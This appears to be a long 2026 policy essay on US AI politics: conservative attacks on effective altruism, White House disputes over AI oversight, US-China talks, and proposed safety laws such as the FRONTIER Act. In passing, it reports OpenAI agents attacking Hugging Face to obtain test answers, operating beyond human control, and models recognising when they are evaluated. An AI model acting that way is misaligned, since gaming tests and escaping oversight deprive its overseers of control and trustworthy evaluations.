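
Suppose a senator asks a policy fellow, a think tank, a university laboratory and a nonprofit that tests models whether AI could escape human control, and all four say yes. If each is twice as likely to say yes when the danger is real as when it is not, and they are independent, the senator should move from even odds to 16 to 1. But if one funder chose all four because they were already worried, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than a single opinion, which would justify odds of only 2 to 1. The senator cannot tell which case applies without knowing who funds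 them.

Some conservatives say effective altruists are secretly influencing the debate over AI regulation. Humans First, a group led by the longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, published a letter in favour of careful AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a campaign that effective altruists had started. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter article, called Humans First a censorship vehicle in disguise. Sacks promoted a similar article on X.

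If effective altruists set up a conservative group and hid their role, voters and legislators would have reason to feel deceived. But outside help in founding the group would not make its supporters' fears false or insincere. According to Dossier, the signatories of its founding document included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who have large audiences of their own and no obvious need for direction from effective altruists.

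People outside Trump's circle share some of these suspicions. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy" and dangerous, and that their talk of AI safety was "bullshit". The donor was anonymous and had invested in an AI company, so the remark adds no evidence for the charge. In April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a former aide to President Bill Clinton, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

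Critics on the left mostly accuse effective altruism of serving Silicon Valley. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, wrote that its excesses went far beyond the AI doomerism that Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the technology elite embraced it because it gave them an excuse to hoard wealth. Trump's allies accuse it of almost the opposite, holding the industry back, but both sides agree that a few rich people should not have this much say. Each side can find some support in the movement's record, since its donors funded OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the people who want to regulate them.

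That principle also applies to the movement's opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that Sacks had recently launched an AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. He is a venture capitalist, and many investors in his field would gain from light regulation. Requiring everyone who lobbies on AI to disclose their funders would help the imaginary senator judge both sides, and neither could call it unfair.

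### How effective altruists and Anthropic answered

Effective altruists were slow to respond and argued about whether to respond at all. About a week after the first Pentagon post, the conservative effective altruist who had started the forum discussion called the campaign the movement's "most serious PR crisis in history", worse than the collapse of FTX. This person, a member of Humans First, feared that millions of Americans who had never heard of effective altruism were learning to think of it as treasonous, and that its leaders were waiting for the trouble to pass.

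Others were calmer. One participant noted that the attacks had sent fewer people to the movement's Wikipedia page than the fight over OpenAI's board, and far fewer than FTX. The conservative replied that people who enjoy partisan attacks probably don't stop to read Wikipedia. Several participants thought that answering Trump would only prolong the story. Another suspected that some leaders privately welcomed the attacks, because being Trump's enemy might attract young people on the left. One enthusiast had written a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", arguing that the two ideals are compatible.

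Funding and staffing for communications were also a problem. One participant estimated that the Centre for Effective Altruism had spent less than $1 million on communications in 2025, about 4% of its budget, while the careers group 80,000 Hours spent $2 million to $3 million a year on marketing. The Centre's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously.

A similar argument had followed Hegseth's post in February. In the forum discussion *Department of War*, one person wrote that they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a reputation problem with half of American politics and was making it worse. Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, later rejected the charges from that dispute that Anthropic and its defenders were hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic.

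By November the organisations were answering more clearly in public. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that the attention was a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, but admitted that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

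Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health and development had received "much more money than AI" for many years. That is a fair description of past funding, but the gap was closing fast. Coefficient Giving's 2026 gift to GiveWell was about as large as its AI safety budget for that year.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the angriest reply. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), he wrote on 20 October that the administration had cut foreign aid, probably causing hundreds of thousands of deaths, and was now attacking people who save lives with their own money. He said he was not an "AI doomer" and believed AI could go well.

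Singer cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, but people who learn about a movement are more likely to be sympathetic to begin with. He also wrote that "misaligned" refers to an AI's tendency to want to destroy humanity, but the word normally means only that an AI does something its makers did not intend. OpenAI's agents were misaligned in that sense when they attacked Hugging Face to get answers to a test. Singer was right that people in the movement had warned about such behaviour years in advance. That should raise their credibility somewhat, though it does not confirm their forecasts of extinction.

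Anthropic distanced itself from effective altruism, which was probably sensible for a company about to sell shares. Its leaders had already denied being effective altruists, and Amodei promoted the benefits of AI on X. The denials do not rebut the charge that a small network has too much influence, because that influence depends on money and personal connections, not on what people call themselves. They also meant that the movement had to defend itself without its most powerful allies.

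Amodei also had dinner with Trump at the White House on Sunday 27 September, according to *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026). Some months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

Amodei's opponents also prepared for the dinner. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a second document, of unknown origin, written in the style of Trump's posts. It accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and mocked him for claiming that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs "as soon as this year. WRONG!" In May 2025 Amodei had said that this could happen within one to five years, so the document used only the earliest date and presented a possibility as a prediction.

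### What the attacks can show about AI

Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using the attacks on effective altruism to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears led to laws. Even if the movement were a cult that cared more about shrimp than about families, as the attacks claimed, that would not show that AI is safe.

A person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, then raise it to 6% after hearing a warning from an effective altruist. If they later learn that the effective altruist would have given the same warning whether or not it was true, they should return to 2%, because the warning was worthless as evidence. They should not go down to zero, because they have learned something about the speaker but nothing new about AI. Calling the danger a hoax requires a separate reason to think that AI is safe.

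People often accept findings from those who have a stake in them. American car insurers save money when cars become safer, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests. People still accept that the crashes are dangerous, because anyone can watch the films. Adelstein made the same point about AI donors when he told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

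A speaker's background matters more when a claim comes with no evidence to check. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, so it is reasonable to ask who influenced it and whether his colleagues all read the same authors. Funding can also affect which research gets done. If donors mainly support people who expect AI to be dangerous, studies that find danger will outnumber studies that look for reasons to worry less, even if all of them are honest. Governments can reduce that problem by paying for their own tests, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute.

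The accounts of the July break-in came from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from effective altruists, and OpenAI had good reason to play it down. Geoffrey Hinton, whose scientific reputation is independent of the movement, thinks Hubinger's figure is reasonable. Williams fears AI and distrusts effective altruists because of their ties to the companies that build it.

Trump's officials had also acted on a warning about AI from outside the effective altruism movement. In June, they forced Fable off the market after hearing from Amazon's chief executive.

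## Disagreement inside the administration and among its supporters

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that while Trump was calling the danger a hoax, some of his most senior officials were meeting almost every day to plan possible guardrails against it. The story also ran in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Atlantic described a split in the cabinet the same week, and The New York Times published its own account on 18 September.

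The Journal and the Times relied largely on unnamed sources, and the same few officials may have talked to both. But some of the evidence is public, such as Trump's abrupt retreat from the stricter testing order in May, which suggests his advisers did not all agree.

### What set off the meetings

The trouble began in April with Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a summary of the Journal's story, one senior official called it a "red flashing light", and urgent calls went on around the clock for days. Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried most about banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money.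 Such a failure can spread because a bank waiting for a payment may be unable to make its own.

Bessent and Wiles, the chief of staff, met Amodei on 17 April. A source told Axios that the matter had reached Wiles because everyone was complaining and there was "all this drama" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that by May Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly AI policy was moving and thought a top White House cyber official was partly to blame. Sacks then persuaded Trump to drop the order, which blindsided and angered Wiles and Bessent, the Journal reported. They later pushed Trump to sign the scaled-back version.

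The near-daily meetings followed. The July attack on Hugging Face made officials more worried about models acting outside human control. White House teams that included Vance studied how a hostile government might use AI against power grids and water systems, sometimes with help from the National Security Agency and the CIA. Health officials joined the discussions of biological weapons.

The Times found that even some of the administration's keenest supporters of AI now took such dangers more seriously. A summary of the Times report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *ترامب يرى «دجاجة تبيض ذهباً»* (2026), also lists global financial instability and attacks on nuclear command systems. Most of these dangers come from people misusing AI, and no senior official in these accounts endorses a forecast of human extinction.

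Nobody was formally responsible for coordinating this. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), another summary of the Times report, notes that Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, rarely took part and that several officials working on AI security had recently left. Wiles filled the gap informally. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. It describes her as the former chief of staff, so the arrangement ended when she left that job.

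### What each official wanted

| Official | Reported position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | Some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models | Unnamed sources |
| Scott Bessent | The same, plus cooperation with China on AI safety | Unnamed sources on oversight; public statements on China |
| Howard Lutnick | Washington should stay out of the industry's way | The Atlantic's report |
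| Pete Hegseth | Stronger barriers around models such as Mythos | Unnamed sources, in May |
| David Sacks | No new regulator and no government approval of models | His own statements |
| JD Vance | Careful rules, and companies that fear their own products should stop | His own statements |

Reports in May already described three camps, an account that TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) traces to two senior officials who spoke anonymously to Politico. According to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at their models. That position is milder than the one some September accounts attributed to them. According to Al Bayan's summary, the abandoned order would have made safety reviews compulsory.

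Hegseth had banned Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military's use of Claude, yet he reportedly wanted tighter control of Mythos because he feared that China would get hold of it. A second unnamed official told The Daily Beast that Hegseth thought the draft order did not go far enough (*Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*). By contrast, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October his subordinate Emil Michael was wary of both a slowdown and new regulation. Their views are compatible if Hegseth wanted to keep models away from China without slowing American companies down.

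Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) repeats The Atlantic's description of Lutnick, which does not fit his department's record well. The Commerce Department forced Fable off the market in June and runs the voluntary reviews, which by October had covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lutnick may dislike regulation in general and still use his powers when the White House asks.

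Lutnick and Bessent also disagreed about chips. In November the Commerce Department published a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. According to its text, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) report in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for being too soft, while Lutnick had resisted restrictions for fear of a trade war. On chips, Bessent was therefore closer to Amodei than to Lutnick. Bessent and Lutnick had also competed to be treasury secretary in 2024, and some of their quarrel may be personal. Trump said of their positions, "You can't say either is wrong or right."

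In early September, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department and the White House science office. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news". Scott Kupor, whom Trump chose in October to help lead a task force on AI, told Curi that people in the administration had different views, "and that's totally fine", but that there was "no daylight" between them and Trump on the need to win.

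### The options, and the objection to compulsory reviews

In May, Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, suggested the strictest known option when he said the White House was studying safety reviews for AI like those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for new medicines. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that other officials had to walk this back. In September the administration was still debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' watchdog, as Hassabis had also proposed. Sacks opposed any new body and said that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

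According to the Times, Trump and his aides thought compulsory reviews of American models would push foreign customers towards Chinese ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards, which would make a review before release much less useful.

The second point applies to open-weight models and hardly at all to Claude or ChatGPT, which run on computers their makers control. The first depends on how long a review takes. By Raschka's measure, the best American model was 93 days ahead of the best open Chinese one in early December. Holding every American model for a 30-day review would shrink that gap to about 63 days. The gap would not shrink by another 30 days with each release, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. A short, predictable review would therefore leave American companies ahead by a smaller margin, while a review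 with no deadline could eliminate their lead.

### The fear of an economic slump

People who had discussed AI with Trump privately told the Times that he also opposed a slowdown because he feared that if the AI boom faltered, markets would crash and the economy would soon fall into recession. Zuckerberg and Huang had told him that the greater danger was China getting ahead.

A collapse in technology shares could start a recession. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by a few cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If a collapse cost American investors $10 trillion and they cut spending by three cents per dollar, spending would fall by $300 billion a year, about 1% of the economy. Technology companies would be cancelling data centres at the same time. The actual market reaction to Amodei's essay was far smaller than this hypothetical collapse.

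Trump's reported fear resembles Bessent's more than their public positions suggest, because both men worried about a financial crisis. Trump thought building AI too slowly could cause one, and Bessent thought hackers using AI against banks could. Someone whose main concern is the economy should weigh both risks, since a serious AI accident could also end a boom that depends on investors' confidence.

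If the Times's sources are right, Trump may have called the danger a hoax partly to reassure investors. That is their interpretation of his motives, and he had openly made the same growth argument for weeks.

### AI in the September talks with China

Bessent brought the more cautious approach to diplomacy with China. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that he would meet Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on Sunday 20 September to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Bessent wanted Trump and Xi to show that their countries were working together on shared risks from AI.

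Officials told the Times that a first agreement was unlikely to include common safety standards or joint reviews of new models. A diplomat thought the best hope was a working group that would build on a Biden-era promise to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise would not address AI agents that behave unpredictably, the problem that had surprised both governments and companies that summer.

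Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, at the meeting in New York, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. For example, if escaped AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only report incidents it knows about, and even OpenAI had been slow to notice what its agents were doing to Hugging Face. A hotline would work much better if companies had to monitor their models and report incidents promptly.

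China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI. They were the first of Trump's second term, but American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi on Thursday 24 September. Trump posted that morning that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Justice Department. Two days earlier he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

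Hours after the post, Xi stood beside Trump and said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". His statement was more cooperative than how Trump had described China's position, but it committed Xi to nothing specific. Xi also had a reason to sound responsible, because he wanted Washington to loosen its chip controls.

Trump's officials had therefore proposed a formal safety channel in the same week that he rejected international control. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a notification system leaves each country free to develop AI as it likes. Early in October, Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but also called for safe development and more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

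### Investors and populists

Trump's supporters were also divided. Kahn (2026) noted in May, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulating AI.

The technology investors around Trump opposed new rules. Sacks feared that regulation would protect the largest companies and slow the country in its competition with China. In September he wrote that if Amodei and Altman demanded their preferred rules as a condition for slowing down, it would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump in 2024, has also made a moral argument. He wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths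 that the technology could have prevented.

Populist conservatives generally distrust AI companies and doubt that ordinary workers will share in the gains from AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was urging Republicans to give AI more attention. In 2025 he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". He had told a conservative conference in 2025 that Americanism could not coexist with a "transhumanist revolution", meaning an attempt to use technology to replace or remake human beings.

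Religious conservatives share that last concern. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both advised Trump, wrote him an open letter. They welcomed AI that could cure diseases but opposed building autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control. Christians who believe God gave humans a unique place in creation have a reason to object to such machines even if the machines prove safe.

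Faith does not reliably predict a Republican's position, however. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House and a Southern Baptist, repeated Sacks's argument that the companies could slow down without Congress (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). He rejected an emergency moratorium and warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. But he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet as soon as possible to agree on an approach to safety.

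Vance had ties to both groups, as a former venture capitalist with a populist following. In September he told companies that if they were "building Frankenstein", they should stop before asking the government for regulation. Like Sacks, he put the burden on the companies. But he treated the danger as a serious possibility, while Trump had dismissed it as a hoax.

Some Republican candidates moved further from Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up. Senator Susan Collins of Maine was milder, asking for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Both were in tight races, which gave them an electoral reason to sound cautious, but they may also have been sincere.

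The investors had better access to Trump, as Sacks's success in May had shown, but the populists had done better in Congress, where they helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. In April, White House officials pressed legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change Republican AI bills, and some of the people involved told Axios that the pressure was inappropriate (*White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*, 2026).

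## Proposed laws in Congress, the states and abroad

On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for Congress to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

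Congress did not lack proposals. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These are the main ones on AI safety that had support from both parties:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Require reports and audits, and allow emergency shutdowns | In House committees in September |
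| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal testing programme | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Senate draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care and a power to block models | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Disclosure bill | Sens. Coons (D), Schatz (D), Britt (R), Lankford (R) | Make certain AI companies disclose more | Announced on 24 September |
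| "Kill switch" bill | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a way for a person to shut a system down | Lieu was promoting it in September |

None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

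The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their duties grow with their size, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table. The money thresholds apply to the previous three years.

| Company | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
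| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report every three months on risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

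A company that broke these rules could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who signed up to receive the companies' reports.

OpenAI might have met the 72-hour deadline after the Hugging Face attack without changing anything. The 72 hours start when a company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, and it went public on 21 July. But a regulator could argue that the 72 hours started in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams first saw agents reaching the internet. The bill counts "loss of control" as an incident but does not define it. The verifier, like an embedded evaluator, would probably have helped more than the deadline, because its work covers models that a company uses only internally.

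The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days each. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

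No one, including the president, could then use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. When the government acted against Fable in June, these rules would still have let officials act within hours, but would have required them to explain the danger in writing, give Anthropic a chance to fix it and notify Congress within three days. A narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, known flaws would probably not have met the definition. But a president could try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners. Courts also could not review the first order until the secretary made it final, unless the company raised a constitutional claim. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore keep its product off the market for up to 45 days.

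Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, credited the sponsors with giving the government this power but objected that companies would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $200 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. The people harmed by the attack might not consider the safeguards adequate, especially if most of the benefits went to others. The largest companies' verifiers would check the company's judgement that its safeguards were adequate and would have to alert the secretary to an imminent danger, but they could not stop a release themselves.

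The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As researchers find ways to train strong models with less computing, even a leading model could fall below the threshold. Sacks had the opposite complaint about another bill, whose threshold he thought would cover too many companies.

### The Senate's proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but would go further by requiring developers to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department before releasing a model. Those that released one without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not override state laws. The senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that the summer's attacks had removed any doubt about the harm AI agents could do, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks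 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also have blocked an unsafe model, though the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

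The other two proposals are narrower. The disclosure bill relies on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A kill switch helps only if someone knows to press it, and OpenAI took days to understand what its agents were doing. The switch also cannot stop copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

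### The congressional leaders

Johnson had already said that the companies could slow down without Congress. On 13 September he told CNN that lawmakers should "not smother American innovation". He signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that would end after the election. He also told reporters that a White House meeting with AI executives was being planned, according to Salon.

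John Thune, one of the three negotiators, is the Senate majority leader and decides which bills reach the floor. The stalled talks are therefore a bad sign for the other Senate bills, which had less powerful sponsors. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Thune could not pass one with Republicans alone. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a series of forums on AI in 2023, which led to a list of recommendations but no general AI law.

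McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that progress might be slow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) was more pessimistic, citing a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. Solender noted that crises still sometimes bring the parties together. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, Congress passed large infrastructure and semiconductor bills with votes from both parties.

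### Why preemption divides supporters of federal rules

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required annual audits, California could demand one every six months under a floor but not under a ceiling.

The argument for a ceiling is that a model is the same product in every state. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can cope with two deadlines, but fifty sets of definitions, forms and audits would take up staff who could be working on safety. A state with strict rules can also end up deciding what people in other states may use, though they never voted for its legislators. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats behind the FRONTIER Act, said he preferred clear, uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

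On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders Thune and Schumer for binding federal minimum standards that states could exceed, along with mandatory independent audits. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. States had passed laws while Congress was still debating, and they can revise their laws faster than Congress can. If a federal law barred states from setting stricter rules and its own standards proved too weak, only another act of Congress could strengthen them.

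In June, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had tried a compromise, a much longer draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, their July bill, would override state law permanently but on fewer subjects.

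Those subjects are safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, all concerning catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply their ordinary laws to AI companies. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules.

The override protects every AI developer from state rules on these subjects, but the federal duties cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a company trained a dangerous model with less computing, neither the Act nor any state could require it to publish a safety report. Congress could fix this by overriding state rules only for the companies the federal law covers. The bill also bans only "new" state obligations, without saying whether that includes laws already in force. The sponsors' call for a uniform standard suggests that it should, but a court might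 have to decide.

### State laws and the complaints against OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and a similar definition of catastrophe. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027.

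Other state laws deal with more common harms. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and it does not let AI systems act as therapists. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it and, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one. Connecticut's Senate approved broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but they died in the state House. In 2026 the legislature passed a narrower bill that covers companion chatbots and automated hiring decisions. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of these state laws in place, but Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws targeted them as well as SB 53.

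In February the Midas Project, Johnston's watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

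OpenAI has since faced a complaint that its Astra releases broke the same law. The stakes are higher this time, because OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might reach "Critical", the level above "high". But the legal difficulty is much the same, because SB 53 makes each company obey rules that it writes itself. A company with a vague framework is therefore harder to catch than one that makes precise promises. A watchdog also cannot sue the company under these provisions, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The FRONTIER Act would have federal officials set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

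### The European Union's call for global rules

Constantin reports that the European Commission called for global rules on AI the week Coxon resigned. It wanted them up for discussion before Trump met Xi later that month. The Commission could not impose such rules on the United States or China, and Trump told the United Nations soon afterwards that the United States rejected global control of AI.

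The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable AI models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. American frontier companies with European customers must already do some of what the bills in Congress would require. This would make an American law cheaper for them to follow, though they would have to satisfy two regulators.

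### The case against legislating now

Opponents can argue that nobody knows what a safe model is, so any standard Congress wrote would be vague or wrong. A company cannot easily tell whether it has taken "reasonable steps" against a disaster that has never happened. Tests may not settle the question either. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that know when people are watching them, as Hashim and colleagues reported. If he is right, a law that relied on tests could give people false confidence.

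This is a good reason to avoid writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker objection to requiring incident reports and audits, which do not require anyone to know how to prove that a model is safe. Reports and audits would also help regulators learn what to require later. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to regulations that officials must review every year.

The FRONTIER Act's cost to small companies depends on its thresholds. A start-up that has raised $30 million cannot have spent $1 billion on AI, so the bill would not require it to pay for an audit. The start-up would have to publish reports and disclose incidents only if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". The reporting and disclosure rules could cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, because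 they have no spending threshold.

The fear that rules will protect the biggest companies is more justified among the companies that the bill does cover. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, the three-year total of $60 million would be 6% of AI spending for a company that has just reached $1 billion, but 0.6% for one that has spent $10 billion. The bill partly offsets this difference by giving the largest companies extra duties. Nobody knows yet whether it does so fully, because that depends on what verifiers charge and no verifiers exist yet.

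The bills differ in how much they could reduce America's lead over China, which is a few months. The FRONTIER Act would cause little delay unless the secretary issued an emergency order, because a company could release a model without prior approval as long as it published its report by the day of release. A law that required government testing before release could shorten that lead. Chinese companies that did business in the United States would legally have the same duties, but American officials would struggle to audit their laboratories in China.

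Julian Gewirtz argued in Transformer that the United States must regulate AI at home if it wants to persuade China to cooperate. American diplomats could hardly ask China to accept inspections that American companies were free to refuse. But China might welcome American rules without matching them.

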